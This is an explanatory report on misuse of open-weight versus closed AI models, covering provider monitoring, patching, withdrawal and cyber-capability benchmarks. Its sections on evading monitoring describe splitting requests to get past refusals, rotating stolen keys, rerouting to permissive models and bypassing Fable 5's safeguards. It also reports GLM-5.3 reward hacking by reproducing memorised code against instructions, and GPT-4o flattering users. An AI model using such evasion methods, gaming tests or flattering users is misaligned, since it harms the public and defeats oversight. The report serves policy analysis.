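Most of OpenAI's reports this year have been about influence campaigns. In June it described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that it had banned for trying to manipulate American debates about AI, and in August it described a Russian group that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In October it banned the people behind a fake, Russian-controlled research centre in Latin America and an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under false names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts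 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI therefore learned about the operation largely from its internal reports, and an investigator who had only the published articles would have had much less evidence.

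These reports are good evidence that providers can catch serious misuse, but they don't show what share of it they catch. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in 20 months, but nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic chooses cases that are notable and new. The trend in misuse is also uncertain. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their study also included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail.

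Some cases began with an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

### How people get past the monitoring

Splitting up the work, as the espionage group did, is still effective. When one Iranian user asked Claude for openly malicious software, it refused nine times out of ten. But Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user later split the work across smaller sessions. Russian-speaking ChatGPT users also asked for malware code step by step after OpenAI's model blocked their direct requests.

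Stolen accounts lead the provider to the wrong person. When a program uses a model through an API, the provider identifies the account by a key, which works like a password. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the malicious requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners.

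Users also come back after being banned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a service that gave virus researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operators returned within days, then changed their software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if the software sent Claude a question it would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, in which case each provider sees only part of the operation.

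An open-weight model may have benefited from the same tactic. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of trying, before it released GLM-5.3, to collect Claude Fable's answers about hacking to train its own model. Fable's safeguards made this difficult. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought these had weaker safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 gained. If the accusation is right, though, a gap in one company's monitoring helped Z.ai add hacking skill to a model that people can run without any provider monitoring them.

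### The cost to honest users

The espionage group claimed to be testing its clients' security, which an honest security tester would also say, so a filter strict enough to stop the group would also stop many real testers.

The problem gets worse because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million security-related sessions, 1,000 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags 900 malicious sessions and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of the sessions it flags are harmless. These numbers are made up, but any filter for a rare kind of misuse has this difficulty.

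Identity checks let verified testers get past the filter, but testers have to apply, and those at small companies or in some countries may not qualify. In biology, Anthropic wants to go further. It concluded from several cases involving toxins that a filter can't distinguish drug researchers from weapons developers, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. People who download an open-weight model don't need a provider's approval to use it.

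Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because a provider has to keep people's conversations and sometimes read them to find patterns. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some businesses protect their privacy with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider doesn't store what they send. The service for virus researchers used such an agreement to hide its content, and Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data.

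With a downloaded model, hospitals and attackers get the same privacy.

### Hosted models and private copies

An open-weight model isn't always unmonitored, because many people use one through a company that hosts it. What anybody can see depends on where the model runs:

| How someone uses the model | Who can read the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its developer | The developer | The developer |
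| Open-weight model, through a hosting company | The host | The host, but the user can move to another |
| Private copy on a rented server | Normally only the user | The company that rents out the server |
| Private copy on the user's own machine | Only the user | Nobody |

A host can take all six steps on the list, but it can also choose not to, and a company that sells access to a model with its refusals removed has little reason to monitor use closely. An attacker banned by one host can also use the same model through another host or download it, while someone banned from Claude has to find a way back in or settle for a different model.

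Users of a hosted model also have to trust that they are getting the model they asked for. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could see this request only because Moonshot had allegedly forwarded it, and neither company would have known about it if the customer had run Kimi privately.

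SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* points out that big cloud companies can shut down a customer's server, but that this power often doesn't exist for home connections and small hosting firms. Even a careful cloud company may have nothing to act on, because an attacker can run the model on one server and launch the attack from another, and any complaints will be about the second server.

### Tracking the model instead of the user

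Developers and researchers can still try to track the models and what they produce when nobody can monitor the users. They can search sites like Hugging Face for uncensored derivatives, as 10a Labs did, and see who uploads them and what the uploaders advertise. This could give early warning of a version of GLM-5.3 trained for hacking, for example, but it won't reveal a version that its maker keeps private.

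A provider can also watermark a model's output. For text, this means slightly changing how the program picks words, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. Tse and colleagues write that people who run a model locally can leave this step out. If the developer builds the watermark into the weights instead, users can remove it by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Watermarks are also of limited use against hacking, because the victim may see only logins and network traffic, which contain none of the model's text.

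A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its output. For example, a developer can train a model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then ask a suspect chatbot that question to check whether it runs on the model. Further training may erase the fingerprint, and the test doesn't work on a private copy, because outsiders can't ask it questions.

### Surveys of exposed servers

Researchers can observe some self-hosted models directly because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for open Ollama servers over 293 days, and they published the results in January 2026.

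SentinelLABS reports 175,108 servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Many weren't online for long. The scans detected 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings. Almost half of all the servers had models that could use tools, for example to run code or connect to other programs.

Most of these servers were running much smaller models than GLM-5.3. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, and the leading families were older versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. That limits what an attacker could do with them, though they would be good enough for writing scam emails. An attacker can also use a stranger's server without permission. The owner then pays for the electricity, and the activity appears to come from the owner's address.

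At least 201 of the servers, or about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only some servers' instructions. The scan would also miss models whose refusals someone has trained away, since they don't need such instructions. The researchers told Reuters that people could use exposed models for hacking, harassment, fraud and other abuse. The scans covered only how the servers were set up and did not record what anyone asked them to do.

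Other counts are very different. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed copies of the program, and NewMaxx (2026) cites the security company Cyera's May 2026 estimate of about 300,000. The 175,108 figure includes every server that appeared at any time in 293 days, so it isn't comparable with a count of servers online at one moment.

These surveys miss the servers that matter most here, because a private copy running on Ollama's default settings doesn't show up in a scan, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to change those settings. Even for the exposed servers, SentinelLABS couldn't identify the type of network in up to 19% of cases, which makes it harder to find the people responsible.

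### What the number of reports can show

When someone misuses a private copy, outsiders can find out only from the effects. A victim may notice an intrusion, police may seize a computer, or a researcher may find malicious software that calls an open-weight model. Even then, it is often impossible to tell whether a model wrote a piece of code, let alone which one. The number of known cases therefore depends on two things:

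known cases = actual cases × share that someone detects and links to the model

Suppose researchers know of ten attacks that used private copies. If they find 5% of such attacks, there were 200. If they find 1%, there were 1,000. Nobody knows the real percentage, so a short list of cases can't show whether misuse is rare or common. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-enabled crime is limited, even though such crime includes misuse of closed models, which companies can monitor.

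Comparing the number of misuse reports about open and closed models is misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI employ people to look for misuse and publish what they find, so their models appear in many reports. A model that criminals used just as much, but ran on their own machines, would appear in far fewer.

Providers occasionally see some private use. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished system. In another case, a Chinese military researcher connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of these local models only because both people also used Claude.

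The reports also contain some evidence that attackers still preferred closed models. Many of the people Anthropic banned had stolen keys, invented identities or come back after earlier bans to use Claude, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model without any of that. Presumably they thought Claude was better by enough to justify the trouble and the risk. But this evidence doesn't cover attackers who were satisfied with a private copy, since they would never have appeared in Anthropic's logs.

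It may also be out of date, because Anthropic's cases end in August 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that month, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. If some of these attackers have since moved to private copies, Anthropic would see only that they had stopped using Claude.

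## Why a published model cannot be fixed or withdrawn for everyone

An attacker who switches from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.3 gets a model that stays the same until they decide to change it. If Z.ai finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the attacker can keep using the old one. Anthropic can change Claude for all its users at once, whether or not they want the change.

### Five kinds of patch

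A patch to an AI system is a change that its developer makes after release to correct a problem. There are five main kinds, and the table shows what happens to each of them. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation.)

| Patch | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | The provider adds it on its servers, and it checks every request from then on | It runs only if the user installs it |
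| Changed system prompt | The provider rewrites it for everyone | The user writes their own |
| Retrained weights | The provider replaces the old weights | The user can download the new weights or keep the old ones |
| Rollback | The provider puts an earlier version back | The user chooses which version to run |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops answering requests | The developer can delete its own download page, but existing copies still work |

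OpenAI used three of these within a week in April 2025, when GPT-4o became too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out retrained weights on Friday, April 25. The new version also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. Willison (2025) noted that the old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

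ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the rollback. The rollback couldn't undo bad advice people had already followed, but it stopped the model from giving more.

If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish corrected weights just as quickly. But a company that had built a counselling chatbot on the old weights would have to hear about the problem, then download, test and install the new version. Until then, its chatbot would keep encouraging people to harm themselves.

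### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

The order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order didn't cover Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality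 in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On June 26 the government allowed some American users to use Mythos 5 again. They included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

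The suspension probably did not prevent much harm. When Anthropic tested other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but if that finding is right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Still, the company was able to withdraw a widely used model within about a day, fix the problem the government had raised and bring the model back.

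Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.2 once it had published the weights on June 16, four days after the order. It could have closed its service and deleted its download pages, but anyone who already had a copy could have kept using it. The US government could have told American hosting companies to remove the model, but this would not have affected a private copy in another country.

Governments had less reason to withdraw GLM-5.2, because it was weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. This reasoning applies less clearly to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which succeeded three times on the Doing Life range, compared with two for Mythos 5. Martin reports that K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks. Moonshot could publish a new version that refuses them, but anyone who downloaded the weights in November can keep using those weights.

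### Why safeguard updates differ from software updates

A company can't force everyone to install a security update for ordinary software either, and some people run old versions for years. But the update protects the person who installs it, so most people have a reason to want it. Many programs also update themselves, or stop working with the company's servers when they get too old, whereas a downloaded model doesn't need the developer's servers.

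A safeguard update restricts the person who installs it, so somebody who intends to misuse the model has a good reason to keep the old version. The share of users who update is therefore a poor measure of how well the update works. Suppose 10,000 people have a model, 20 of them intend to misuse it, and 95% of all users install the update. That leaves 500 people with the old version. If the 20 were as likely to update as everyone else, only one of them would still have the old version, but all 20 may well have kept it.

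Honest users may also skip an update. Fable 5's new filter interferes with some harmless debugging, and a programmer with a downloaded model could decide to go without the filter for that reason.

The comparison with software works better for flaws that harm the user. A hospital doesn't want a model that gives its patients dangerous advice, so it will probably install a corrected version if it hears about one. Publishing one can therefore greatly reduce accidents while doing very little about deliberate misuse.

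### Trying to take a model back

Microsoft tried to withdraw part of an open-weight release in 2025. On August 25 it published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns text into up to 90 minutes of realistic speech with up to four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code for running the model. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

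By then, others had copies. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a page on a site for sharing Python software, offered a backup of the code from about two days earlier, and its author said they had backed up the models too. A later collection, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, includes the missing code, which volunteers had restored. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which permits such copies, and the collection uses the same licence.

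Microsoft removed only some of the material. Its page still links to the weights of one version of the speech model, though it has disabled the online demonstration. The removal may have deterred some casual users, but it didn't affect the backups.

This means that, as Tse and colleagues put it, a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed loses some time and customers but can still publish it, whereas it can't undo a wrong decision to publish. The developer also has to decide before it knows what people will discover about the model. A copy that seems fairly harmless today could become more dangerous if somebody finds a better way to fine-tune it or builds better tools for it, although it could also become less dangerous as defences improve.

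### How flaws pass to derivatives

Most people who build on an open-weight model inherit its faults. Microsoft built VibeVoice on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and warns that VibeVoice inherits any biases, errors or omissions in that model. Fine-tuned models can also inherit their base model's weaknesses to jailbreaks, according to *One Leak Away* (2025). Tse and colleagues point out that when many products use the same few base models, one flaw can make them all fail in similar ways.

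Correcting the base model doesn't correct the derivatives. A company that fine-tuned the old version usually has to fine-tune the new one and test the result. Someone else may then have to compress it again, and the developer of an app has to install it. If half of the people responsible act at each of these three steps, only one app in eight gets the correction:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

It is unknown how many people pass on a correction, but it can be lost at each extra step. The original developer may not know whom to warn, because people who upload a derivative can name the base model on its page but may not do so. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use a model's weights to infer which models it came from. These could help to find some of the unlabelled derivatives, but not private ones.

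Known problems can persist in published models and pass to their derivatives. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code on the user's computer. The study searched public software for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project, despite the warnings. People had also fine-tuned 419 derivatives from flagged models. One flagged model, which judges the tone of a text, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Some of its 24 fine-tuned derivatives had inherited the unsafe file format.

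A project that names a model may no longer run it, and these flaws were in the files, not in how the models behave. But a file that can run hidden code endangers whoever opens it, so developers had a selfish reason to avoid these models. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed that developers checked where the models came from. Updates that only add refusals will probably spread even less.

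A derivative can also have flaws that its base model doesn't, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that nothing ensures anyone tests it before people use it. Each new generation can move further from the version that the original developer tested. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch for this that a company can apply to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. The company still has to decide whether to use the model as it is, patch it or block it, often without knowing exactly how the supplier trained it. The patch could help a careful company whose supplier has accidentally weakened a model's refusals, but someone who chose the model because it doesn't refuse won't apply it.

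### What users gain from a version that stays the same

Fable 5's customers lost access to the model on a Friday evening and didn't get it back for almost three weeks. A hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own machines doesn't have to worry about losing access this way. The concern is greatest outside the United States, because the US order that cut off access was aimed at foreigners. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

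Central updates can also spread mistakes. An update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI had started rewarding the model partly for thumbs-ups from users, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's tests before the launch had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The update then reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. People who run a downloaded model can test an update before installing it, and can go back to the old version if they prefer it.

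Researchers need a fixed version so that others can repeat their experiments. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, so two groups could have studied "GPT-4o" a few months apart and tested different models. A provider can keep old versions available, but it decides for how long. A researcher who has downloaded a model can test the same weights years later, including to check the developer's safety claims.

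The hospital has to maintain its own copy of the model. If researchers discover that the model gives dangerous advice about a drug, nobody will fix the hospital's copy unless the hospital finds out and acts.

### What can still be done after release

Companies that host a model can do the most to limit misuse, but only among their own customers. If Z.ai publishes a corrected GLM-5.3, a host can switch all of its customers to the new version. Tse and colleagues consider the main remaining means of control to be the sites that distribute weights and the companies that deploy models, and suggest that they check users' identities and monitor use.

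Licences mainly influence businesses that want to avoid legal risk. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), companies are likely to follow a licence's restrictions for this reason, but it is doubtful that developers could enforce them in court. It isn't clear that copyright covers a model's weights, and the developer may have no way to sue people who got the model from someone else. A licence can still give a website grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited a licence when explaining a removal.

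Many licences contain no restrictions for a developer to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models had permissive open-source licences, while 17.8% had custom licences that restrict use. A developer can put stricter terms on its next release, but people who received an earlier one under a permissive licence can generally keep using and sharing it.

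Other defences don't depend on controlling the model. If a software company fixes a flaw that a model can exploit, customers who install the fix are safe from that attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would stop some people who already have instructions from a model. These measures work because the attacker needs something besides the model, such as a vulnerable server or a supplier. Someone who uses a copy of VibeVoice to imitate a relative's voice is much harder to stop, because they can send the recording straight to the victim.

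## What capability benchmarks show and what they leave out

A model that nobody can recall is dangerous only if it is capable enough to do harm. Researchers often describe the capability of open-weight models by their lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. For hacking, the main estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months. That gives defenders time to fix their systems using the best closed models before attackers can download anything as good.

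### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website, and allowed each model five attempts per task. The easiest 18 tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually take an expert with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

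AISI then tested the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release.

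From these results, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the cyber range results, partly because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

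American government testers got a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, also found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI combined several benchmarks with a formula that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*skill* − *difficulty*))

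Each model gets a single skill score and each task a single difficulty score, chosen to best fit the results. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, 400 extra points of skill multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 1% of the time, the better one should solve it about 9% of the time.

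The formula is based on the assumption that hacking is a single skill, and CAISI's own scores don't quite fit that. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview on problems from hacking competitions (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%), which requires a model to write exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

The research group Epoch AI has a cybersecurity version of its general capability index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general AI capability, Epoch AI has measured an average lag of only four months since January 2026. This suggests that hacking is one of the areas where open-weight models are furthest behind.

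### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and the American institute, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 also failed to produce any exploit that could run the attacker's own code.

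K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven of ten. The exploit results alone would have understated the threat K3 posed to a badly defended company.

In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Faisal gives the details:

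| Range | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Inside a small company network with antivirus software running | Completed 3 of 10, average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10, best run reached step 21 |
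| Zero Energy | A secured network with no planted route and no known weakness | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". Two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy in every run they finished. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027.

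Ten attempts per range are enough to show that the two models have broadly similar abilities, but not which one is better. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 20% would take nearly 300 attempts with each model. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that could complete Zero Energy one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of failing all 12 attempts.

The ranges also had no active defenders. AISI had planted a route through both versions of Doing Life, and none of the networks used cloud services. In a statement that Martin quotes, the institute said that neither version "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". These limits matter less for comparing the two models, because both faced the same networks. But one model may set off far more alarms than the other, and a range without defenders can't measure that.

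### What a lag in months can mean

A lag of four months can mean a small gap in capability when progress is slow and a very large one just after a sudden jump. AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind, but on CAISI's ExploitBench run it scored 21.4%, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Mythos Preview had come out only two months before GLM-5.2, and AISI counts it among the largest jumps in hacking skill it has seen.

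The dates are also debatable. The lag is nearly five months when measured from Mythos 5 to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights rather than to K3.1 Pro's launch. Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model at that level, since Epoch AI describes it as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, the lag runs from April to November, or about seven months.

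*How far behind are open models?* points out two more problems. The first model to reach a given score has often been a little lucky, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Closed models therefore have more chances to reach a score early by luck, which makes the lag of open models look longer than it is.

The other problem is that a lag can be dated to either its start or its end. OpenAI's o1-preview reached one threshold in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached it 4.3 months later, so that could be the lag for September or for January. Defenders want to know how long they have from today, which they can't learn by measuring past models. AISI acknowledged this limit in July, warning that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Within five months, K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5.

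### Errors in the scores

Some scores are too low because testers didn't do enough elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through methods such as trying different prompts, better tools and longer runs. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, its scores were 5 to 10% lower, even though the prompt does little more than set out the format of the answer.

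AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The same closed models were still the nearest match when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task. But an attacker can spend weeks improving the tools around one model, or fine-tune it for the job. CAISI didn't test any modified copies of GLM-5.2, so its results don't measure what fine-tuning could add.

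Other scores are too high because of contamination, meaning the model saw the test material, or something very close to it, in training. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test that no developer could have trained on, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%, yet the two were only 1.5 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions. Contamination is one possible reason the gap was smaller on GPQA Diamond. Another is that its questions have become too easy to separate the best models.

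*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related problem that the testing company Irregular found with GLM-5.3. Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach other machines, and it wrote and repaired its own tools.

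In a different test, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed successful runs and found that in about 80% of them, the model had recalled the program's code from memory. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. No rule forbade this, and closed models do it too. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't prevent it, because the code is in the model's weights. But a model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed. That doesn't work on a flaw that was in the program all along, which is the kind someone looking for unknown vulnerabilities needs to find.

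Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by breaking the rules of the task. A tester who checked only the final answers would have counted these runs as successes.

None of this shows that GLM-5.3 is harmless. A model can't complete a multi-stage attack on a simulated network just by having memorized a program, so the three scenarios GLM-5.3 completed are stronger evidence of its ability than a score on planted flaws.

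### Equal ability, unequal access

Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't show who can use the ability it measures. In its December test, AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. This was reasonable because if a filter had stopped Mythos 5 halfway through an attack, the result would mostly have measured the filter instead of the model's skill.

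But hardly anyone else can use Mythos 5 in that form. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at writing exploits. The K3 test in July also measured the American models in a form that few people can use. The testers switched off the models' outer safeguards, and The Decoder describes the abilities they measured as nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 were about equally good therefore compares a model that anyone can download with one that most attackers can't get.

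News reports of benchmark scores rarely mention differences in access to the models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) compares GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym with 83.8% for Mythos 5. A defender can learn very little from a 0.7-point difference, and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 half a year behind. The two models differ much more in access, which neither score measures.

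### A simple model of misuse

A rough formula shows how access and ability combine:

expected successes = attempts × share not blocked × success rate per attempt

The share not blocked is the fraction of attempts that the provider's safeguards don't stop. Suppose an attacker can choose between a closed model and a somewhat weaker open-weight one. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Attempts | Share not blocked | Success rate | Expected successes |
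|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Open-weight model | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |

In this example, the closed model is four times as likely to succeed when nothing blocks it, but the attacker can expect 50 times as many successes with the open-weight model because they can make ten times as many attempts and get 20 times as large a share of them past the safeguards. Even if the closed model succeeded every time it wasn't blocked, the attacker could expect only 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 successes.

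Now suppose that the open-weight model can't do the task at all:

100 × 1 × 0 = 0

A model that isn't capable of a harmful task won't help someone carry it out, even if they can run it a million times cheaply and without anyone noticing. K3.1 Pro and Zero Energy may be an example of this, although 12 attempts aren't enough to be sure.

Other numbers can reverse the result. An attacker with a stolen account might get half of their requests through and be able to make only ten attempts with either model. The attacker's expected number of successes is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 1 with the closed model and 10 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.5 with the open-weight model. Nobody can fill in the formula with measured values, because the share of real attacks that the safeguards block is unknown.

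The formula also leaves out several things that matter:

- *Dependence between attempts.* The formula gives five expected successes whether the 100 attempts are independent or, as can happen on a single network, all succeed or fail together.
- *Bans.* A provider that blocks one request may close the account, which also prevents every later attempt.
- *The size of the harm.* A break-in at a hospital group can do more damage than a hundred at small shops. If each success with the stronger model did 100 times as much harm, the closed model in the table would be the more dangerous of the two, by 10 units of harm to 5.
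- *What would have happened anyway.* Some attackers would have succeeded with older tools, and the formula counts their successes as if the model had caused them.

### Two arguments about what matters

People who think that control properties matter more than small differences in score can set out their argument like this:

1. Attackers can use only the capability they can get access to.
2. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so on many tasks they succeed somewhat less often.
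3. The control properties change the number of attempts, and the share that anybody blocks, by much more than that.
4. A slightly weaker open-weight model can therefore add more harm than a slightly stronger closed one.

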